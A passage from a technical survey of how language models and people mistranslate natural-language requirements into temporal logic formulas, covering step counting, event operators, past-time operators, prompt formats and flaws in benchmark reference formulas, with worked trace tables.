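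| G(a → (b ∨ X b)), the expert's | true | true | false | true |
| G(a → X X b), the tool's | false | false | true | true |
| G(a → (X b ∨ X X b)) | false | true | true | true |
| G(a → (X b ∧ X X b)) | false | false | false | true |

The expert counts the present state as the first of the two steps. Most people would probably start counting at the next state, and on that reading both the expert's formula and the tool's are wrong. "Within two steps" would make the window clearer but would still leave open whether the present state counts. In STL, F[0,2] b includes the present and the next two steps, so it corresponds to another formula, b ∨ X b ∨ X X b.

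The same question comes up when a sentence mentions no number. For "Once a happened, b won't happen again", the expert wrote G(a → X G ¬b). Without the X, the formula would also forbid b at the moment a happens, so it would be false on a trace where a and b are both true at position 0 and never again. The expert's formula is true on that trace.

Models make some counting errors even when the meaning is clear. "Whenever a is enabled, b is enabled three steps later" means G(a → X X X b), yet the open model Bloom failed to translate it until Cosler and colleagues supplied partial translations from Codex. Danso and colleagues found that models often misjudged whether a trace satisfied X X X X F x1, which only requires x1 to be true at position 4 or later. The same models were reliable on formulas with a single F or G.

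People also find it hard to count time steps. In one expert-written item, *a* must always hold but has two time steps to recover if it fails. Another item allows "not *a*" for at most two time steps. The reference formula for both is ¬G ¬(a ∧ X a), which is equivalent to F(a ∧ X a) and requires only that *a* hold twice in a row at some point. If the intended meaning is that *a* never fails three times in a row, the formula should be G(a ∨ X a ∨ X X a).

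| Trace | G(a ∨ X a ∨ X X a) | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| a is true at positions 0 and 1 and never again | false | true |
| a is true at every second position | true | false |

The reference accepts a system that fails forever and rejects one that always recovers after a single step. It also does not fit the other reading of "at most two time steps", in which a may be false in only two states of the whole trace. Both items, along with "a releases b", are among the five that Cosler and colleagues' tool never got right, so at least three of those five have a reference that does not match the sentence.

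### Events and states

In signal temporal logic (STL), models also add operators for events. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 28,880 English and Chinese requirements about physical signals such as voltage and altitude. Its version of STL includes the operators "rise" and "fall". For a condition p, rise(p) is true at time k when p was false at time k − 1 and is true at time k. For example, rise(current > 75) is true only at the moment the current goes above 75, while current > 75 stays true for as long as the current is above 75.

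The researchers sorted 75 incorrect formulas from GPT-5.4 by type of error, after removing cases where the reference was at fault. In 30 of them (40.0%), the model had added an event operator that the requirement did not call for, usually because of a phrase such as "rises above" or "drops below". A wrong number or unit appeared in 26 formulas (34.7%), and a signal name that differed from the reference also appeared in 26. The counts add up to 82 because some formulas had more than one error.

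In the paper's example, if the current "surges past 75 amperes", the voltage must have been stable until then. The reference formula uses current > 75 as the condition, while GPT-5.4 wrote rise(current > 75). Both formulas appear in the paper without an outer G, but in the table, the rule is assumed to apply at all times.

| Time | Current | current > 75 | rise(current > 75) | Voltage stable so far |
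|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | false | false | yes |
| 1 | 80 | true | true | yes |
| 2 | 90 | true | false | no |
| 3 and later | 70 | false | false | no |

The run violates the rule under the reference's condition, because at time 2 the current is still above 75 amperes and the voltage has already become unstable. It passes under GPT-5.4's condition, which applies the rule only at time 1. An event operator in a rule's condition weakens the rule. The rule can also miss a current that is at 80 amperes from the start, because that current never crosses the threshold from below.

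Adding the rise operator to the part of a requirement that states the duty makes the requirement stronger. "The aircraft must rise above 3,000 metres within 60 seconds" might become F[0,60] rise(altitude > 3000). This formula rejects a flight that starts at 3,500 metres and stays there, while F[0,60](altitude > 3000) accepts it.

Ye and colleagues call GPT-5.4's formula incorrect because "surges past" does not necessarily describe a crossing. This is debatable, since a current can hardly surge past 75 amperes without having been lower before, and many engineers would take the phrase to describe an event. The benchmark counts only explicit transitions as events, but a model cannot infer this rule from the sentence. For some requirements, the event reading is the only sensible one. If a counter must go up by one "each time the current rises above 75 amperes", a formula without "rise" would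 require it to go up at every step while the current stays above 75 amperes.

Sometimes the two versions mean the same thing. One item requires that a pitch angle above 0.8 degrees "fall back below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds", and the reference uses F[0,15](pitch < 0.5). Since the angle starts above 0.8, it has to cross 0.5 to get below it, so adding "fall" would give an equivalent formula. The benchmark's automatic scoring compares the structure of formulas, so it would still reject this one.

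The 40% figure therefore includes real errors, defensible readings and perhaps some harmless differences. Similarly, Ye and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote the signal name rotational_speed where the reference has rpm, a substitution human graders would accept.

Human grading changed the scores of other models considerably. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference on 26% of the English test items, but when people judged a random sample of 100, they accepted 53%. The paper reports no such check for GPT-5.4, whose automatic score was 22%.

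### Numbers and units

The numerical errors are less open to interpretation. A phrase such as "within half an hour" has to become an interval in seconds, and 10,000 feet has to become 3,048 metres if the signal is in metres. One of the paper's examples, F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89), combines three conversions, where 102.89 is 200 knots in metres per second.

The effect of a wrong interval depends on the operator. If a model writes 30 instead of 1800 seconds for half an hour, F[0,30] is too strong, because the system has only 30 seconds to respond. G[0,30] is too weak, because a boiler that must keep its pressure low for half an hour would pass even if the pressure rose after one minute.

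The benchmark contains such errors too. In one item, a robot arm must stay within 5 centimetres of a target, but the reference allows only 5 millimetres in each direction. The reference also describes a square instead of a circle.

Ye and colleagues trained a small model, also called ReasonSTL, to leave conversions and arithmetic to ordinary programs. Training rewarded it for using "rise" and "fall" only where the requirement explicitly described a transition. The model's formulas matched the reference on 51% of the English items and 47% of the Chinese ones, compared with 42% and 33% for a version trained without written reasoning or outside programs. Because the versions differ in both respects, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from more reliable arithmetic. When people judged the English formulas, ReasonSTL scored 53%, the same as Claude Opus 4.7. Its large lead under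 automatic scoring seems to have come mostly from learning the benchmark's conventions.

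## Confusing past and future

Many requirements specify what must have happened earlier, using words such as "before", "already" or "since". A model can translate such a requirement into a formula that requires the event to happen in the future instead of the past. It can also choose the wrong past operator.

### How the past operators work

Only two of the four past operators, Y and S, need their own definitions. Y φ is true at position i when i > 0 and φ is true at i − 1. φ S ψ is true at i when ψ is true at some position j ≤ i and φ is true at every position k with j < k ≤ i. In *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002) treat the other two as abbreviations, where O φ ("once") abbreviates true S φ and H φ ("historically") abbreviates ¬O ¬φ.

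Suppose a system may give access only to logged-in users. In the following trace, the access at position 2 breaks this rule and the access at position 4 does not.

| Position | True propositions | Y login | O login | H ¬logout | ¬logout S login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | login | false | true | true | true |
| 1 | logout | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | access | false | true | false | false |
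| 3 | login | false | true | false | true |
| 4 | access | true | true | false | true |

Only the formula in the last column gives the right result at both accesses for the right reason. G(access → O login) accepts access after a logout, because the earlier login still satisfies O login. G(access → H ¬logout) rejects every access after the first logout, even if the user logs in again. G(access → Y login) happens to give the right results here but would reject an access two steps after a login.

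Nothing comes before position 0, so Y ¬open is false there while ¬Y open is true. Moving a negation past Y therefore changes the formula's meaning. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) also lists a "weak yesterday" operator, Z, which is true at position 0 regardless of its argument.

The letters for past operators also vary. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) uses P for "at some time in the past", which is O here. *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024) uses P in its prompts for "in the last step", which is Y here.

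### "Beforehand" in three versions

One of the expert-written sentences in the nl2spec benchmark is "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand." Here are two correct translations and a wrong one:

- G(b → Y O a) uses past operators. Whenever b holds, a held at some earlier position.
- (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)) is the expert's formula, with future operators only.
- G(b → F a) reverses the order. Whenever b holds, a holds then or later.

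The first formula needs Y because O includes the present. Without Y, G(b → O a) would accept a trace where a and b first occur at the same step, although "beforehand" requires a to occur earlier.

The first two formulas agree on every trace. If b never occurs, both are true. Otherwise, let k be the first position where b holds. The past formula requires a to hold at some position before k, and that position then precedes every later b. The expert's formula requires a position where a holds, with no b there or earlier. Since k is the first position where b holds, this is equivalent to a holding somewhere before k.

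| Trace | G(b → Y O a) | (F b) → (¬b U (a ∧ ¬b)) | G(b → F a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only at 0, b only at 1 | true | true | false |
| b only at 0, a only at 1 | false | false | true |
| a and b only at 0 | false | false | true |
| a at 0, 2, 4, ..., b at 1, 3, 5, ... | true | true | true |
| b at 0, 2, 4, ..., a at 1, 3, 5, ... | false | false | true |

The reversed formula wrongly rejects the first trace and wrongly accepts three others. The mistake is easy to miss in a system that repeats the same steps, because G(b → F a) is true as long as a keeps recurring. A model checker then reports success even if the first b came before any a.

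The tense of an English sentence does not determine whether its formula needs past or future operators. Cosler and colleagues' item "Once a happened, b won't happen again" has the reference translation G(a → X G ¬b), which uses future operators, but the past-operator version G(b → ¬Y O a) is equivalent. Both rule out b at any step after a. A future-only formula for a sentence about the past is therefore wrong only if it gets the order of events wrong.

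Past operators can also prevent a different mistake. The expert's formula for "a can only happen if b happened before", ¬a U b, wrongly requires b to happen. G(a → Y O b) does not, because it is true on a trace where neither a nor b ever occurs.

None of the studies discussed here counts how often models reverse the order. Cosler and colleagues' tool eventually translated the "beforehand" sentence correctly, since that sentence is not among the five that still failed after three rounds of corrections.

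### Equal power, different length

The "beforehand" sentence is an instance of a general theorem. For every formula with past operators, some future-only formula is true on exactly the same traces, so past operators add no expressive power to LTL.

The theorem compares formulas at position 0, and two formulas that agree there can differ at later positions. On the trace with a at 0 and b at 1, G(b → Y O a) is true at position 1, because a was true earlier. The expert's formula is false at position 1, because b is already true and the earlier a no longer counts. The difference matters when either formula is used as part of a larger one.

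Laroussinie and colleagues illustrate the problem with an alarm. G(alarm → O problem) means that the alarm never rings without a problem at that moment or earlier. At position 0 it is equivalent to ¬alarm W problem. Now suppose the alarm has a reset button, and the rule should start afresh after each reset:

| Formula | Problem at 0, reset at 1, alarm at 2 |
|---|---|
| G(reset → G(alarm → O problem)) | true |
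| G(reset → (¬alarm W problem)) | false |

The first formula allows the old problem to count as a reason for the new alarm, which Laroussinie and colleagues say is probably not the intention. They study an extra operator, N ("from now on"), which excludes everything before the current moment when the formula after it is evaluated.

Past operators can make formulas much shorter. Laroussinie and colleagues prove this with the requirement that every state matching the first state on the propositions p1 to pn also match it on p0. In the past version, ¬Y true holds only at position 0, so O(¬Y true ∧ p1) gives the initial value of p1. The formula makes one such comparison for each proposition, so its length grows linearly with n. A future-only formula can list every combination of values that p1 to pn might have in the first state, but there are 2ⁿ of these, more than a million for n = 20. Laroussinie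 and colleagues show that every future-only formula for this requirement grows exponentially with n.

### Why monitors use past operators

A runtime monitor has to judge a run from what it has observed so far, and Ulus points out that the truth of a past formula depends on nothing else. Cohen and Peled describe the classic algorithm. For each part of the formula, the monitor stores whether it was true in the previous state, and uses this to work out whether it is true now:

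- O φ is true now if φ is true now or O φ was true one step ago.
- φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago.

A program can monitor G(b → Y O a) by storing a single bit that records whether a has already occurred. It raises an alarm at the first b without an earlier a. A monitor for the reversed formula, G(b → F a), would never raise an alarm, because a could still occur after any b.

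Security policies often depend on history, as in the login example. Danso and colleagues note that past-only formulas are popular for security properties because a monitor can check them. TemporalGuard, described in *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), treats a conversation with a language model as a trace and checks it against past-time safety policies. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) splits written policy clauses for military software agents into several parts and checks the past-time part with an existing monitor, MonPoly. In such systems, a mistranslated "before" or "since" can let a forbidden action through.

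### Past sentences in Danso and colleagues' tests

Danso and colleagues tested translation into past operators on 294 sentences, made by rephrasing requirements in the past tense. The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced 72.96% equivalent formulas when given the Python prompt and asked to revise its first answer.

The paper's tables show that models do better on the past than on the future, although its text says they do slightly worse. The average rate of equivalent formulas was higher for the past with every prompt format: 43.9% against 31.9% with the minimal prompt, 45.5% against 32.1% with the detailed one, and 52.6% against 46.2% with the Python one. Of the 42 combinations of model, prompt format and way of asking, 40 had a higher rate for the past, and in the other two the rate for the past was lower by about one percentage point.

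As in the future test, the reported rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash are too low. In this test they are exactly half the share of checkable formulas that are equivalent. Gemini 1.5 Flash's best result appears as 34.98% in the appendix and as 69.96% in the paper's summary. The next table therefore covers only checkable outputs, with rates calculated from the counts in the appendix.

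| Model | Future, equivalent among checkable | Past, equivalent among checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% | 61% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23% | 39% |

Across all models, the share rises from 47% to 60%. The two tests used different sentences, so this rise does not show that past operators are easier. The future test also included 141 items from textbooks and papers, but these probably don't explain the gap, since the models did about as well on them as on the rest.

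Rephrasing future sentences as past ones may have made some formulas simpler. A trace has a beginning but no end, so the past has no counterpart to "infinitely often". G F a requires a to hold infinitely often, and F G a requires it to hold at every position from some point on, but their mirror images, H O a and O H a, are both true exactly when a holds at position 0. Cohen and Peled, who also rephrased sentences this way, changed "q1 never holds from some point in time on" to require that q1 be false from the start of the run up to some past moment. The mirrored formula, O H ¬q1, only means that q1 was false at the start.

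The equivalence check itself may also have raised the past scores. NuSMV evaluates formulas at position 0, where there is no past to look back on:

| Formula | Equivalent at position 0 to |
|---|---|
| Y a | false |
| O a | a |
| H a | a |
| a S b | b |

If the reference is H a and a model writes O a, checking H a ↔ O a at position 0 finds no difference. Comparing them at every position requires checking G(H a ↔ O a). Danso and colleagues do not say whether they added the G. If they did not, their check counted some wrong formulas without an outer G as correct. This problem does not affect references such as G(b → Y O a), because their G already covers the later positions.

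### Which past operators models mix up

Danso and colleagues report that models occasionally confused Y with H, but give no count. "The door was closed one step ago" is Y closed, while H closed means it has been closed all along. After position 0, H closed entails Y closed, so writing H instead of Y makes a requirement too strong, and the opposite mistake makes it too weak. As with F and G, the effect reverses when the operator is in the condition of an implication.

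The wrong nesting of Y and S mentioned earlier was more common. The paper gives the example "It previously held that if x1 was true then x2 was true before that", but includes neither the reference formula nor a model's. If "previously" means one step ago, a correct translation is Y(x1 → Y O x2), where O x2 is short for true S x2. A model might instead write (Y x1) → (Y O x2). Suppose x1 and x2 are both true only at position 3. At position 4, the first formula is false because x2 was not true before x1. The second is true because its Y O x2 counts back from position 4 and so includes position 3.

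Models even had trouble judging whether past-time formulas were well-formed. In tests by Danso and colleagues, they often rejected correct formulas that contained Y, H or S. They also accepted some formulas in which S had no left operand.

The paper credits the Python prompt with better past translations, at 69–72% for the top models against 59–63% with the other prompts. But the top models were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only the Python prompt. The two models that received all three formats did no better with it than with the detailed prompt:

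| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 59% | 66% | 57% |

### A faulty definition of "since"

The detailed prompt in the paper's appendix defines "since" incorrectly. According to the prompt, p S q is true at position i if q is true at i and p is true at every position from some j ≤ i up to i. Because j can be i, the definition requires only that p and q are both true at i. Under this definition, ¬logout S login would be true only at a login, and an access one step later would break the rule.

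The same prompt gives conflicting instructions. It forbids past operators, then lists Y, O, H and S among the permitted symbols, and finally allows only F, G, X and U as temporal operators.

This is the prompt for translation into future operators, where a faulty definition of "since" should do little harm. The appendix does not include the prompts for the past test, so it is unclear whether they have the same faults. The printed Python prompt defines "since" correctly, with a program that searches backwards for the most recent q and then checks that p holds at every position after it. If the detailed prompt for the past test had kept the wrong definition and models had followed it, they should have done worse with it than with the Python prompt, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. This is weak evidence because the number of sentences that need "since" is unknown.

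### An earlier test by Cohen and Peled

In 2024, Cohen and Peled rewrote 30 of the 36 nl2spec sentences in the past and tested several OpenAI and Google models on them.

| Model and method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, list of operators only | 10% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 570 examples | 30% |
| GPT-3.5, list and three solved examples | 43% |
| Gemini, list and three solved examples | 47% |
| GPT-4, list and three solved examples | 93% |

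Given only the list, GPT-3.5 mixed future operators into its formulas, confused Y with O and did not connect "whenever" with H. Gemini also confused Y with O at times and misused S. The fine-tuned model was trained on sentences such as "the robot visited q4 two steps ago", but could not translate a conditional combining two such statements, one about three steps ago and one about two.

GPT-3.5 also made a scope error. The sentence required the robot always to be at q1 and never to be at q2 while at q3, but GPT-3.5 wrote H q1 ∧ (q3 → ¬q2), with no H in front of the second part. A monitor using this formula would report a violation in the state where q2 and q3 are both true, then return to "true" in the next state.

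Cohen and Peled also asked GPT-4 to list the past operators without any help. It left out Y and described an "until in the past" in which φ holds until ψ becomes true. In φ S ψ, φ holds after ψ becomes true, so GPT-4 had kept the order of "until". But when they asked how a monitor should update "q1 Since q2", GPT-4 gave the correct rule.

GPT-4 scored 93% in Cohen and Peled's test, far above the 64% for GPT-4o in Danso and colleagues' past-time test. The models may have been almost the same, because Danso and colleagues' list of versions identifies their GPT-4o as gpt-4-0613, a GPT-4 model from 2023. Thirty sentences are too few for a precise score, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Cohen and Peled's prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation and spelled out how to use H and S, while the detailed prompt printed in Danso and colleagues' paper tells the model to output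 only the formula. The sentences also differed, and Cohen and Peled do not explain how they decided whether a translation was correct.

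## What may cause the errors

A model may write a wrong formula because it learned a bad habit from people, misread the English, misunderstood an operator or followed an unhelpful prompt. The formula alone is not enough to identify the cause, but each cause would produce a different pattern of errors, and existing results make it possible to partly distinguish them.

### Mistakes that people make too

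If models pick up errors from text that people wrote, they should make the same kinds of errors as people, in roughly the same proportions. Much of what is known about people's errors in LTL comes from *Little Tricky Logic*, a study by researchers at Brown University. In four rounds over two years, they surveyed 90 students in a logic course, 57 students who took the course a year later, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

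In the first round, students wrote questions for one another, because experts tend to overlook what confuses beginners. In the later rounds, participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a trace satisfied a formula. The questions were simple, and most concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Translating English into formulas was the hardest task. Both later groups of students got 47% of the formulas wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, the students got 23–24% wrong and the researchers 15%.

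The study labels each wrong answer with one or more error categories. For each category, the table gives the total for written formulas in the last three rounds and a similar error by a language model.

| Error in people's formulas | Labels | Similar error by a model |
|---|---|---|
| G missing or superfluous | 64 | GPT-3.5 left H, the past counterpart of G, off half of a formula |
| Another condition missing | 42 | GPT-5 mini left out the ban on overrides during EMCON |
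| F, G or U misused | 25 | GPT-5.2 wrote F in place of G |
| Different but reasonable reading | 19 | GPT-5.4 treated "surges past 75 amperes" as an event |
| Right condition at the wrong position | 17 | Codex wrote X X b for "in the next two steps" |
| Wrong connective or proposition | 17 | Codex wrote G(a ∧ b) for "whenever a holds, b holds as well" |
| F missing or superfluous | 13 | GPT-4o required an immediate choice where the reference has F |

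Some of the parallels are close. In the study's example of a wrong connective, a person turns "if x then y" into "both x and y hold", which is the same mistake Codex makes.

The proportions of error types are harder to compare. People rarely swapped one temporal operator for another, and when they misused F, G or U, they had usually added an operator. GPT-5.2, with the simplest LTL instructions, mostly confused operators. But Newcomb and Ochoa found missing operators more often than misused ones, which seems closer to the human pattern. The studies differ in their models, sentences and ways of classifying errors, so neither result establishes whether models and people make each type of error in similar proportions.

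Even experts can easily misjudge a formula. Several students made a common error by writing (G red) U ¬red for a light that stays on for a while and then goes off. The study calls this formula unsatisfiable, but it is true on every trace where the light is off at position 0, because "until" then does not require its left side to hold.

#### The follow-up study

For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 further answers. Two groups of advanced students in Britain and a group of researchers at a symposium answered questions about finite traces. Students in an American course on embedded systems answered two sets of questions about ordinary LTL. They had only a textbook to prepare them for the first set, and they answered the second, harder set after a lecture. The table gives the percentage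 of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging traces | Describing formulas | Writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| British students, 2024 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Researchers | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| American students, before the lecture | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| American students, after the lecture | 20 | 39 | 63 |

The follow-up adds several categories of error. For "red is on exactly once", 24 answers had the form F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula is too weak because it only requires red to be on at some position and off at every later one, so it also accepts a light that is on at positions 0 and 2. A correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red).

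Some beginners also thought that X X X red covers all of the next three states, although it covers only the third. Eleven students translated "red cannot stay on for three states in a row" as G ¬X X X red, which forbids red at every position from 3 on.

Codex's X X b for "in the next two steps" could come from the same misconception or from reading the phrase as "two steps from now". Because the same wrong answer can have different causes, *Little Tricky Logic* distinguishes a mistake, which is a wrong answer, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea that may have produced it. The researchers had students think aloud to tell the two apart. Nobody has done the equivalent for the model errors above.

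#### Has anyone tested the match?

None of the studies discussed here has sorted people's and models' errors on the same sentences into the same categories. Danso and colleagues came closest by taking 306 test items from *Little Tricky Logic*, but they did not apply its categories to the models' formulas. It is also unclear how many of these items people had translated. The first survey round produced 87 questions that required a formula, the later rounds used five, and Danso and colleagues do not explain how they got 306.

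Even a close match between model and human errors would not prove that models learned their errors from people. LTL has few operators, so a short formula can be wrong in only a limited number of ways. Any poor translator, human or model, will sometimes leave out a G or put a condition in the wrong place.

The English wording could also mislead people and models independently. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon re-examined the wrong formulas from the last two rounds of the 2022 study and linked 12 of the students' 25 mistakes and 12 of the researchers' 15 to known features of English. Most involved sentences such as "the door will open when you approach", which can describe one occasion or a general rule. Someone who has one occasion in mind will leave out the G. In other cases, people seem to have relied on "and" to mean "and then", as it often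 does in a story, although ∧ does not specify order.

Under one requirement, whenever the red light is on, it must go off at the next step and come back on one step later. A researcher translated this as (F red) → X(¬red ∧ X red). In a story, "the next state" would be the one after the light was on, but in the formula it is position 1, no matter when the light comes on. GPT-5.2 translated "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)" as (F prop_1) → G ¬prop_2, which has the same structure, although this English sentence allows the formula's reading.

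Gordon suggests that language models probably share these weak points but tested no models. The link to the human errors is also tentative, because Gordon labelled the answers alone and counted a feature even if it explained only part of a mistake, and the category counts cover at most ten of the researchers' twelve. If the explanation is right, a model could make these errors even if its training data contained no wrong formulas, and adding words such as "at all times" to the sentence should prevent many of them.

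### The output format

Models are trained on far more Python than LTL, so they may interpret a requirement correctly but make errors when writing it in LTL. If so, they should do better when they can answer in Python. Danso and colleagues report that they do, and call this their most notable finding. The average rate of equivalent formulas was 46% with the Python prompt and 32% with each of the two text prompts.

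As in the past-time test, these averages cover different models. Only the Python average includes the strong Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the text averages include the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini. For the two models tested with all three prompts, the average rises from 22.8% with the minimal prompt to 25.9% with the detailed one and 28.2% with Python, so the gain from Python is 2 to 5 points rather than 14.

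The two models also responded differently. The next table shows their results with three solved examples in the prompt. The outputs that seem to have been entered twice make the reported rates too low, so the table also gives the number of equivalent formulas and the number that NuSMV could check.

| Model and measure | Minimal | Detailed | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reported rate | 20.71% | 28.27% | 33.29% |
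| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equivalent / checkable | 154 / 361 | 235 / 417 | 269 / 414 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, reported rate | 26.30% | 23.48% | 23.82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, equivalent / checkable | 186 / 363 | 166 / 355 | 186 / 394 |

Claude produced 115 more correct formulas with the Python prompt than with the minimal prompt, but 81 of these already appeared with the detailed prompt, which asks for ordinary LTL. Definitions of the operators therefore probably helped Claude more than the Python notation did. Gemini produced 186 correct formulas with both the minimal and the Python prompt. Its rate fell with Python because more of its outputs were checkable and the additional ones were wrong.

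The Python prompt also has a flaw that may have caused some errors. It requires a formula for which the included program prints "TRUE" on exactly the right traces. The program works on finite traces and treats X as undefined in the last state, so it never evaluates G(a → X b) as true. Even if no earlier state violates the rule, the last state makes the whole result undefined. A model that followed the program literally might therefore avoid this formula, although it is the correct translation of "whenever a holds, b holds in the next state". The paper gives no results by type of formula, so it is unclear whether this happened.

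More detail in a prompt can also reduce accuracy. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 70 requirements, with and without a formal grammar of LTL in the prompt. All four were less accurate with the grammar. The best one, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 68.5% to 34.2% correct. Its share of well-formed outputs also fell, from 95.7% to 57.1%, although a grammar should help a model write well-formed formulas.

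Unfamiliar notation may therefore explain some of one model's errors, but it is not a general cause.

### Misreading English or misunderstanding LTL

If a model does not understand the operators, it should also fail at tasks with no English to translate, such as Danso and colleagues' two trace tasks. The table compares results on those tasks with results on translation, again with three solved examples in the prompt. For translation, it gives the share of checkable formulas that were equivalent to the reference.

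| Model and prompt | Translation | Judging traces | Writing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Python | 60% | 98% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Python | 59% | 69% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python | 65% | 63% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detailed | 56% | 78% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, detailed | 47% | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, detailed | 53% | 73% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini, detailed | 39% | 62% | 64% |
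| GPT-3.5 Turbo, detailed | 13% | 56% | 55% |

The two Gemini models in the first rows translated about equally well, although one judged traces almost perfectly and the other got nearly a third wrong. Claude translated better but judged traces worse with the Python prompt than with the detailed one. Skill at judging traces evidently did not limit these models' translations. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, did little better than guessing on the traces, so it may have been unable to interpret the operators at all.

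Gemini 2.5 Flash could have earned its near-perfect score without knowing any LTL, because the Python prompt supplies a program that evaluates formulas, and the model could follow it step by step. The translation prompt contains the same kind of program, yet the model got four in ten checkable formulas wrong, so its difficulty must lie mostly in translating the sentence into a formula.

That difficulty could still arise either because the model misinterprets the requirement or because it interprets it correctly but fails to produce a formula that expresses it. One could distinguish these causes by giving a model the English requirement and a trace, without a formula, and asking whether the trace meets the requirement. Danso and colleagues' six tasks do not include this test. Some apparent errors will also be defensible readings of the requirement or the result of faults in the reference formulas.

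#### Nested operators

Danso and colleagues report, without giving figures by depth, that models judged traces less accurately when formulas had more deeply nested operators, especially repeated X or a mixture of F and G. They saw the same weakness when models wrote traces. Neither task involves an English requirement, so nesting must be difficult in itself. This fits the results on VERIFY, where a fine-tuned Llama 3 model did much worse on the most deeply nested formulas. But such formulas also tend to need longer sentences, so the drop in translation accuracy may have more than one cause.

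The models recognised violations more easily than they constructed them. With the detailed prompt, they correctly rejected 71% of the violating traces and accepted 64% of the satisfying ones. This may be because one state with the light off is enough to reject G red, while accepting it requires checking every state. When the models had to write traces, violating traces were harder than satisfying ones. To violate F red, for example, a trace must keep the light off in every state.

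The scores for written traces may understate the models' ability to apply temporal logic. The paper lists an "error" percentage for this task without defining it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with three examples, 74% of outputs are correct and 24% are errors. If "error" means that the checker could not process the output, only about 2% of the outputs were usable traces that were wrong. Finite traces may also have caused errors in both tasks, because whether a formula such as G F red holds depends on what happens after the last state shown.

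People also judge traces more accurately than they write formulas. In the follow-up survey, the British students got 2–3% of the trace questions wrong but 21–25% of the formulas. As with the models, part of the difference arises because the trace questions are yes-or-no. Still, a model's wrong formulas don't necessarily result from a wrong interpretation of the operators.

### Prompt examples and training data

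Models might also fail because they have seen too few good translations. If so, solved examples should help, especially ones that resemble the test sentences.

Cosler and colleagues tried this with Codex. With two general examples in the prompt, the model translated 16 of the 36 expert sentences correctly (44.4%). When they replaced these with four examples drawn at random from the 36, the score rose to 21 (58.3%), even though some of the new examples also lacked brackets.

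However, the four examples stayed in the test set, so the prompt contained their answers. Codex had previously failed on three of them, which means it had solved 15 of the other 32 sentences. If it got all four examples right after the change, it solved 17 of those 32, a rise from 47% to 53%. Cosler and colleagues describe the improvement as slight.

Adding three fixed solved examples raised the reported rate for future operators in only 5 of 14 combinations of model and prompt format, although Danso and colleagues write that solved examples generally helped. The largest gain was three points, for GPT-4o with the minimal prompt, while GPT-4o Mini's rate fell from 44% to 33% with the same prompt. For past operators, the examples helped in 8 of 14 combinations. The appendix does not include the examples, so it is hard to tell why they sometimes lowered the rate.

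Fixed examples may be the wrong ones for many sentences. Andresel and colleagues' tool searches a library for the solved examples most similar to each new requirement. Placeholders replace the propositions so that the search matches sentences by structure rather than subject. The library has 137 pairs. The researchers also prepared a version without the 15 pairs that overlap with Cosler and colleagues' benchmark, so that the examples would not give the model the answers.

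Fine-tuning provides many more examples, but its benefits often do not carry over to sentences unlike those in the training set. When Cosler and colleagues tested a T5 model that other researchers had fine-tuned on more regular sentences, it translated 2 of the 36 expert sentences correctly. The models fine-tuned on VERIFY also scored low, even though its training set is large and varied.

Models without special training also seem to depend on familiar patterns. Newcomb and Ochoa found that their six models did well when a requirement divided clearly into a trigger, a response and a time relation. The researchers had rated the requirement about repeated connection attempts as hard, but all six models translated it correctly because its wording matched common patterns with "if" and "until". The exception for EMCON and HERO did not fit such a pattern, and models repeatedly got its implication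 wrong.

If models translate requirements that follow standard patterns more accurately, they may be reproducing formulas they have often seen, or those requirements may just be worded more clearly. Rewriting the same requirement in several equally clear ways, some close to a standard pattern and others unusual, would help to distinguish these explanations. If accuracy fell only for the unusual wordings, a lack of similar training examples would be the more likely cause.

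## Whether different model families make the same errors

If English wording misleads models, or if they learn mistakes from formulas that people wrote, then models from different developers should often make the same errors. An engineer who checks a translation against a second developer's model could then mistake a shared error for a correct translation.

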